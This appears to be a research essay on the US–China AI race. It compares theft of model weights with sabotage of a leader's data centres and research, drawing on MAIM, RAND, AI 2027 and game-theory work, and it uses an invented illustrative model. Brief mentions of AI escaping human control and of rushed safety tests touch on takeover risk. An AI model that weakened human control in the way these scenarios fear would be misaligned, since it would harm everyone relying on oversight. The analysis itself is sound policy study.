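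The difference between the two figures, about 17%, covers cases in which China has done serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Much of the danger must lie in these cases, although Delaney gives no estimate for war and the United States could respond by simply rebuilding its data centres.

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them make a large difference to the result. It would be 15% if each estimate were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

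The second estimate seems the most doubtful. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes and nuclear explosions, with hiring criminals to damage power lines and assassinating researchers in between. He thinks China is much less likely to take the more dangerous ones. Cyberattacks between countries are already routine, but strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside normal behavior. A six-month delay is a lot to expect from cyberattacks, so China would probably have to do something more dangerous. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

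He expects the United States to back down because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might offer to slow its own AI as well. China would have much less chance of a settlement if it attacked American projects while hurrying to finish its own. This is an important limit on sabotage as a way to catch up, because the leader is more likely to tolerate it from a state that wants everyone to stop than from one that continues its own projects in the hope of overtaking.

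### When leaders might attack first

Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on research on preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its position to get worse. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of conditions that make such an attack tempting and applies it to three scenarios. Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter most. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. A belief that change will be fast and that the first country will keep its advantage raises the odds further.

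A state with these beliefs might still hold back if it thought an attack would fail or have consequences it couldn't accept. Burdette and Demelash therefore consider war unlikely in absolute terms. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs confidently about a technology that doesn't exist yet and also think they can destroy it with acceptable consequences.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND work that a government convinced of AI's importance also gains a reason to attack. This is awkward for people who think powerful AI is coming, because they usually want governments to understand it. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor policy, since they may find out suddenly and react badly, but a campaign to alert them could do harm if it stressed only the danger of coming second.

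Burdette and Demelash also find that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. This reverses the usual MAIM scenario, in which the laggard attacks. The finding makes some sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons for stopping others. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival based on a guess about what AGI can do. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous moment is when a second state is about to end the leader's monopoly, and theft is one of the fastest ways to end it.

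*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory and reaches a gloomier result. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. When the game is applied to the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to others.

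The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish each other for cheating and so learn to cooperate. Perhaps this doesn't hold when one round can decide the rest. The results of such a model depend on the values its author gives to each outcome, so it can show how two sensible governments could resort to sabotage, but not how likely this is.

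American advice on whether to disrupt a rival's AI or steal it also depends on who is ahead. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China gets there first, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer the technology or steal it.

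Press coverage concentrated on the first idea. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put Chinese data centres in the headline. But the French technology site Developpez.com quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Officials in Beijing may well see such proposals as more threatening than Stokes intends, particularly if the exercise goes ahead.

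### Riding it out

A state that could survive a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack that rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a policy for the United States on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering the new military capabilities that AI might give an opponent. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

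Mazarr's proposal is similar, with more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't build much trust, so he relies on protected and dispersed data centres and on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. He believes this secure ability to retaliate kept the nuclear peace during the Cold War, and that MAIM's constant threat of a first strike is the wrong lesson to draw from it.

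Both ideas work only if a country can withstand the arrival of superintelligence. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither side suddenly gains an absolute advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Recent progress fits neither view perfectly. AI has advanced very unevenly across fields, as Mazarr predicts, but in fields such as hacking it has gone from failing a test to passing it every time within a few months.

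Resilience can also alarm rivals. Even if the United States moved its data centres underground only to protect them, China could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects too drastically. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might even advise against level 5 security, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal, and few governments would agree to leave something so valuable poorly protected.

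Protecting a country's other assets is less provocative than theft or sabotage. China could make its nuclear command systems harder for an AI to attack without reducing America's lead or threatening anyone's data centres. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before some could be launched. A lagging state that believed this would not need theft or sabotage to survive, although it might still want to steal model weights for its economy.

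### Is theft the safer choice?

In *AI 2027*, theft leads to American sabotage, tighter security and military moves around Taiwan. This is only one forecast, but there are good reasons to take such a reaction seriously.

A leading state can repair the damage from sabotage, but it can't get back a stolen copy of its model. Criminal charges and sanctions may discourage the next theft, but they don't stop the rival from using the model it already has. To do that, the leader has to interfere with the rival's chips, power supply or research. The most useful response to theft may well be sabotage, and it has to come quickly, before the rival has used the stolen model to improve its own.

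The leading state may not know that it has suffered only a theft. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that intruders who want only information look much like intruders preparing an attack, because both need access to the same systems. An American official who learned that Chinese hackers had reached the machines holding a frontier model would have to consider whether they had also tampered with it. The developer might stop using the model while it checked, so the thief could cause a delay without meaning to.

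The early Cold War gives some reason to think that theft would not lead to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union for stealing the secrets of the atomic bomb, perhaps the most important military secrets in history. After the Soviet bomb test of 1949 and the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1950, it prosecuted spies and hurried to build a hydrogen bomb. Some Americans wanted a preventive war, but when Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start one, the Truman administration disowned the idea.

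But the United States learned of the Soviet atomic theft too late to do much about it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain detects the theft of its model the same morning, weeks before China can get much use from the model. This gives the leader a short period, which Truman never had, when retaliation could still preserve its lead. Good detection protects a company against further theft, but it may also make the first theft more dangerous for everyone.

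Theft can give a lagging state that fears domination less reason to gamble on an attack, because the state becomes safer when the gap narrows. One reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing weights could count as a kind of maiming attack, since it reduces the leader's relative advantage without breaking anything. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Their warning also suggests that the chance to steal can make a state less likely to attack.

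If so, perfect security for the leader's weights would carry some risk, because it would remove the laggard's least violent option. This is a weak reason to leave the weights unprotected, since others might steal them too, and a theft by Russia would do little to reassure China. The leader could reduce the laggard's fear by openly sharing some of its technology or agreeing to limits that both sides could check.

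The calming effect also depends on who is more afraid after the theft. China may relax when it gets Agent-2, but the American government has just lost a lead it was counting on. It may allow less time for safety tests, or decide it must act before China catches up completely. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the fear that theft creates in the leader could be more dangerous than the fear it removes from the laggard.

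The amount stolen at once probably also affects the risk of retaliation. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for a long time without reprisal, and the United States authorises sabotage only when China steals a whole model at once.

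## Under what conditions does a state gain more from theft than from sabotage?

A lagging state that wants to narrow the gap will usually gain more from stealing the leader's model than from sabotage, as long as it has the chips and researchers to use what it steals. Sabotage suits a state that can't use a stolen model, or one that mainly wants to delay a particular system the leader is building. A simple mathematical model roughly shows when each option is better. It is illustrative and doesn't come from the published literature. Its numbers are invented, though some resemble those in *AI 2027*.

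### The break-even slowdown

The unit is a month of ordinary progress, meaning what a leading project would achieve in a month without help from AI. The model has six quantities:

- G, the gap between the two states at the start, in months of ordinary progress
- L, the leader's speed, in months of ordinary progress per calendar month
- a, the lagging state's speed without the stolen model
- b, its speed with the stolen model
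- u, the share of the gap that theft closes
- T, the number of calendar months the lagging state is looking ahead.

If neither side interferes, the gap after T months is G + (L − a)T. A theft closes uG of it at once and then lets the lagging state work at speed b instead of a, so by the end it has narrowed the gap by uG + (b − a)T. Sabotage that removes a share s of the leader's speed narrows the gap by sLT. The two are equal when

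s = [uG/T + (b − a)] / L

This is the break-even slowdown. If a state expects its sabotage to slow the leader by less than this, theft will narrow the gap more.

Suppose G = 6, L = 3, a = 1.2, b = 1.5, u = 1 and T = 6. The gap G and the leader's speed L are close to those in *AI 2027* just before the theft, when China is six months behind and Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. The thief's speed b is half the leader's, as Cotra's formula gives for a thief with half the leader's chips.

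If nobody acts, the gap grows from 6 months to 16.8 months over six months. With a theft, it grows to only 9 months. To match that, sabotage would have to slow the leader by (1 + 0.3)/3, or about 43%, which is equivalent to stopping all its work for 2.6 of the six months. Dean expects Chinese sabotage to slow the United States by 3% in August 2027, which would leave a gap of about 16.3 months. Theft would narrow the gap about 14 times as much as a slowdown of that size.

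Even so, the theft doesn't produce lasting parity. The two states are level on the first day, but the leader then pulls ahead by 1.5 months every month, so after four months the gap is back to six months. Catching up through sabotage is even harder. Sabotage would have to cut the leader's speed by 60% just to stop the gap from growing, and by 93% for the lagging state to draw level within six months.

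### What changes the break-even

| Change to the example | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| The state looks 24 months ahead | 18% |
| The gap at the start is 12 months | 77% |
| Theft closes only half the gap | 27% |
| The stolen model closes the gap but doesn't speed up research | 33% |
| All three speeds are ten times higher | 13% |
| The state can't use the model at all | 0% |

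A longer time horizon favours sabotage, because a theft closes the gap only once while a saboteur can keep slowing the leader down. Over a very long period, the break-even slowdown falls towards 10%, which is the thief's gain in speed divided by the leader's speed. But the saboteur has to do more damage in total over a longer period. An 18% slowdown over 24 months adds up to 4.4 months of lost work, compared with 2.6 in the original example, and the saboteur has to sustain it while the leader repairs the damage and improves its defences.

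In the first 2.2 months, even sabotage that stopped the leader completely would narrow the gap less than a theft that worked immediately, though few thefts would. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, the leader has made another three months of ordinary progress by then, so the theft closes only half of the original gap.

The six-month gap may also be too small. In *AI 2027*, China is six calendar months behind, but if OpenBrain was already working at twice the ordinary pace, its lead could be worth 12 months of ordinary progress. The break-even would then be 77%, which hardly any saboteur could achieve.

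The effect of a general speed-up is harder to judge. If all three speeds were ten times higher, the leader could make six months of ordinary progress in six days, so closing a gap of that size would be worth little. But the gap would probably have grown too, and if it were also ten times larger, the break-even would again be 43%. For a lagging state, theft is therefore worth more the longer the leader would need, at its present speed, to cover the gap between them.

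The formula treats every speed as constant, but in *AI 2027* both countries' research gets much faster during the year. This acceleration makes both theft and sabotage more valuable than the formula implies. Sabotage that delays one AI model also delays the research that model would have sped up, and a state that steals a model can use it to build its own successor sooner. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

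### Matching the leader or delaying it

A lagging state may care less about the size of the gap than about when the leader will finish a system the lagging state fears. Suppose the leader needs another 36 months of ordinary progress to finish it. The table assumes that any sabotage continues until the leader finishes.

| What the lagging state does | Gap after six months | Leader finishes the system after | Lagging state finishes it after |
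|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| Steals the model | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Slows the leader by 3% | 16.3 months | 12.4 months | 35 months |
| Slows the leader by 43% | 9 months | 21 months | 35 months |

Theft gives the lagging state no extra time, since the leader finishes after 12 months whether or not its weights are stolen. Sabotage that slows the leader by 3% gains the lagging state 11 days, while a 43% slowdown gains it nine months if the saboteur can sustain it until the leader finishes. If the 43% slowdown ended after six months, the leader would have lost only 2.6 months of work and would finish after 14.6 months.

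The last column matters to a state that could accept the system as long as the leader didn't have it alone. If nobody acts, the leader has a monopoly for 23 months. Theft cuts this to 12 months, and a 43% slowdown cuts it to about 14. By this measure theft does slightly better than very heavy sabotage, although a year may be more than enough time for the leader to use its advantage.

Some states may fear the system no matter who builds it, for instance because they expect its developers to lose control. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI races, treats research itself as adding to a shared risk of disaster. On that view, theft raises the risk because it speeds up a second project without slowing the first. Sabotage lowers the risk for as long as it slows the leader, unless the leader makes up the lost time by cutting safety tests.

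Theft could also affect how carefully each side works. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause. In the model, a frontrunner's lead may let it pause, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A successful theft should weaken that temptation, but it also takes away the lead that would have let the frontrunner pause. In *AI 2027*, a lead of about two months is all the time OpenBrain has to check whether Agent-4 is safe.

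### Adding risk and retaliation

So far the model has assumed that every operation works and that nobody hits back. With those two things included, theft is the better way to narrow the gap when

(chance that theft works × months it closes) − cost of retaliation for theft

is greater than

(chance that sabotage works × months it closes) − cost of retaliation for sabotage.

In the original example, a successful theft closes 7.8 months of the gap and a 3% slowdown closes about half a month. Even a theft with a one-in-ten chance of success would close more of the gap on average than a guaranteed 3% slowdown. If the theft had an even chance, sabotage that was sure to succeed would have to slow the rival by about 22% to match it. These averages leave out the access the state might lose if its attempt failed. That access could be very valuable if a much better model is due soon.

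Retaliation by sabotage can be counted in the same way. Dean expects that by December 2027 American attacks will be slowing Chinese research by 40%. If a theft immediately provoked attacks on that scale, the thief would lose 3.6 months of progress over the six months, and its gain would fall from 7.8 months to 4.2. Sabotage that slowed the leader by 23% would then match the theft, if the saboteur stayed hidden and suffered no retaliation. The leader might have carried out some of its attacks anyway, so only the extra ones should be subtracted from the thief's gain. The leader would have to slow the thief's research by 87% to cancel the whole gain.

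The risk of war can't be measured in months of research, because no number of months would compensate a government for losing its cities. This risk counts mostly against the larger kinds of sabotage. An attack that destroyed a quarter of the leader's compute might slow it by a quarter and close 4.5 months of the gap in six months. That is still less than the theft would close, and the risk of war would be much greater. Over 24 months, the same attack would close more of the gap than theft if the leader couldn't replace the chips in that time, but a rich country at war would probably find some replacements.

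### When both sides can sabotage

Only one state makes a choice in the model, whereas in game theory the other side can respond. In Root's prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each do better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

For example, suppose two equal states each work at three times the ordinary speed, and each can slow the other by 20%. If neither sabotages the other, each makes 18 months of progress in six months. If both do, each makes only 14.4 months of progress and neither gets ahead. A state that stopped while its rival carried on would end up 3.6 months behind, so if each cares mainly about its relative position, neither will stop.

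If the same two states stole from each other instead of sabotaging each other, neither would lose any progress, and each might pick up methods it had missed. Their companies would have less reason to invest in new models if a rival soon had them too, but this would do harm more slowly than sabotage. Root's main result compares sabotage with cooperation, so it doesn't settle whether either state would do better by stealing.

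*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a different choice, in which each of the two countries can develop AGI at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to the risks. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a large benefit, while the other benefits from adopting the technology later. Countries tend to speed up when being first is worth more than the risks they see in hurrying. If they think the risks are greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

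This game doesn't include theft or sabotage as choices, but it helps explain how they differ. Sabotage changes the odds of coming first, while theft makes coming second less bad because the second country gets the technology sooner. A country that trusted its spies to steal the technology would therefore have less reason to hurry, though its rival might hurry more if it expected to have only a few months before the next theft.

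### Sabotage in other contests

Economists have studied sabotage among colleagues, athletes and companies. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review this research. In the basic theory, a contestant keeps increasing its sabotage until

extra chance of winning × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = extra cost of sabotage

Sabotaging a rival and hiding it take effort and may bring punishment, so contestants should sabotage less when losing is almost as good as winning. Experiments support this. A state that can steal the winner's model an hour after it is finished has much less to lose by coming second, so it has less reason to sabotage its rival.

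With three or more contestants, sabotage has another drawback. If Russia slowed the United States down, China would also benefit, without spending anything or risking retaliation. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to leave public goods for others to provide. A stolen model helps only the thief, unless the thief shares it. Each lagging state therefore has reason to steal for itself and hope that another state carries out the sabotage. In theory, there should be less sabotage as the number of contestants rises.

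There is little evidence for this prediction. One experiment found that the number of contestants had no effect, but each act of sabotage hurt all the saboteur's opponents, so no contestant could benefit from another's sabotage. It's also doubtful that the prediction applies to a race in which only China is close behind the United States, because China would get most of the benefit of any delay and would have good reason to cause one itself.

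There is better evidence on whom contestants attack. When there are several rivals, they usually direct most of their sabotage at the strongest one. A study of judo world championships, which counted penalised defensive moves as sabotage, found that lower-ranked fighters used more of these moves, and used them more against higher-ranked opponents. Fighters also made more of them after a 2009 rule change allowed one without a penalty. Lagging states have rarely attacked a leader's nuclear facilities, which could bring nuclear retaliation. If the judo results are any guide, they may be much less restrained about small cyberattacks, which leaders have usually punished lightly.

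Sabotage makes little sense as a way to win when the leader is out of reach, and studies of football and horse racing found less of it when one side was far ahead. But a state that has given up on winning may still want to stop the leader from finishing. Most models of sabotage leave this out because, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, they assume that somebody always wins the prize, which need not be true of a patent race. It need not be true of a race to superintelligence either, and the deterrence thesis MAIM depends on states being able to prevent anyone from winning.

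In laboratory experiments, the threat of retaliation discourages sabotage, but if retaliation can provoke more in return, the two sides may keep hurting each other until both reach the worst possible result. In another experiment, contestants worked harder in the early rounds when nobody could see who was ahead, because taking the lead no longer made them a target. An AI company might similarly avoid some sabotage by hiding its best model. But hiding it would also make it more worth stealing, because rivals can't distill a model they can't access.

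### Following closely

If theft can keep the gap small, a lagging state may not need to attack. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt that China would sabotage American AI. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China very likely could steal a model if it wanted to.

At the illustration's original speeds, a state that stole a new model every four months would never be more than six months of ordinary progress behind. If all the speeds were ten times higher, it would need a new model every 12 days to stay that close, and each time it would have to move several terabytes out of a data centre whose operators were alert to theft. A state with as many chips as the leader would fall behind more slowly and could manage with fewer thefts, but China has far fewer chips.

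So the argument works best while AI progress is slow, when a lagging state has least to fear anyway. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay similarly argued that states have less reason for sabotage only if they are highly confident that the gap will stay small throughout. A government would have to decide in advance whether it could rely on its spies once AI did most of the research. If it decided too late that it couldn't, it might not have time to prepare effective sabotage.

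### Theft as a kind of sabotage

The same reader counted stealing weights as an attack on the leader's project. Chowdhury and Gürtler also include stealing a rival's information among their examples of sabotage and mention the Watergate break-in of 1972. A thief could do this sort of damage without taking the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations could also eliminate a substantial part of a leader's lead. Stealing the leader's algorithmic secrets might be one of them.

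Whether theft can replace sabotage depends on what the lagging state fears. In the original example, a theft and a 43% slowdown both leave a gap of nine months after half a year, but the leader has made 18 months of ordinary progress after the theft and only 10.2 after the sabotage. The two outcomes are about equally good if the lagging state fears that the leader will be much stronger. But if it fears a system that could disable nuclear forces or escape human control, and the leader could build one with 12 months of progress, only the sabotage prevents that within the half year.

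A theft can also slow the leader a little by accident, because the leader then searches for other damage and works under stricter rules. If this reduced the leader's speed by 5% for six months, the theft would close another 0.9 months of the gap. But the theft could instead speed the leader up if it frightened the government into spending more. In *AI 2027*, the White House adds security staff to OpenBrain after the theft, and the company's research continues to speed up.

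### States without a strong AI programme

A state that can make little use of what it steals, like Russia in *AI 2027*, has u = 0 and b = a in the model. The break-even slowdown is then zero, so any successful sabotage narrows the gap more than theft does. Sabotage may still not be worthwhile, because a state that is years behind will remain years behind after slowing its rival by 3%.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. This seems right, but Russia also has the most to gain from leaving the sabotage to China, which would benefit most from a delay and is better able to bear the burden. If China preferred to steal, though, the sabotage Russia wanted might not happen.

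Such a state could still get some use from stolen weights. It could run a few copies to help its hackers or to look for weaknesses in its own defences, which takes far fewer chips than research does. It could also pass the weights on to a country that can make more use of them. Banerjee considers the possibility of a state selling them to another government, and a state that feared an American monopoly more than a strong China might give them to China. Russia could narrow the American lead over China this way without sabotaging anything, although it would become more dependent on China.

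Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might choose war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal from them, but this is only partly convincing. In *AI 2027*, Russia can barely use its rivals' models, so losing the chance to steal them shouldn't make it desperate. The loss would matter more if Russia were relying on a few copies for its defence, or on China to make use of them. Losing the ability to disrupt the leader seems a stronger reason for war, since disruption might be the only way left to prevent a system that Russia feared.

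War would also be a bad choice for Russia in most circumstances. Russia can deter an attack with nuclear weapons as long as it believes they will work, and protecting its command systems makes that more likely. Its leaders would be tempted to use force only if they were confident that American AI was about to make those weapons useless. Even then, they would have to believe that an attack could stop the Americans in time, and they would be starting a war with a nuclear power without knowing whether it would.

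### Doing both

A state that can use stolen weights doesn't have to choose between theft and sabotage, and in the model their benefits add up. Theft combined with a 3% slowdown leaves a gap of about 8.5 months after half a year, hardly better than theft alone. With a 43% slowdown, the gap is only 1.2 months. If that sabotage continued until the leader finished the feared system, the leader would have it to itself for about three months instead of 23.

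The order of theft and sabotage matters a good deal. Suppose a state can slow the leader by 43% for three months and can steal its model at the end of the third month. If it sabotages first, the gap after six months is 4.5 months. If it steals first and then sabotages, the gap is 0.6 months. A complete theft closes the gap however far ahead the leader was, so earlier sabotage doesn't narrow it any further. Earlier sabotage also means that the stolen model contains 5.1 months of new progress instead of nine. If the sabotage corrupted the leader's model, the stolen copy would have the same fault.

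If a state steals first, the leader will probably be more alert afterwards. A state that wants to do both would therefore have to prepare the sabotage before the theft and hope the leader didn't find its second way in when searching its systems. The best time for the sabotage would be while the thief was still getting the stolen model to run, because the leader is then moving ahead while the thief gains nothing. Dean's forecast has a similar order, though in it both countries carry out attacks.

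Combining theft with sabotage is also the most provocative choice. If a state stole the leader's best model and then attacked the leader's research, the leader would probably see an attempt to overtake it and know that it had little time to respond. The attacker could hardly claim that it only wanted everyone to slow down.

It sometimes makes sense to sabotage first. If the leader is weeks away from a system that the lagging state can't tolerate, a copy of today's model won't help, and the state has to act before the training run ends. A state that is short of chips now but expects new factories to open in a year might also try to delay the leader until then. Theft would be worth more to it later, when it could run enough copies of the model to greatly speed up its own research.
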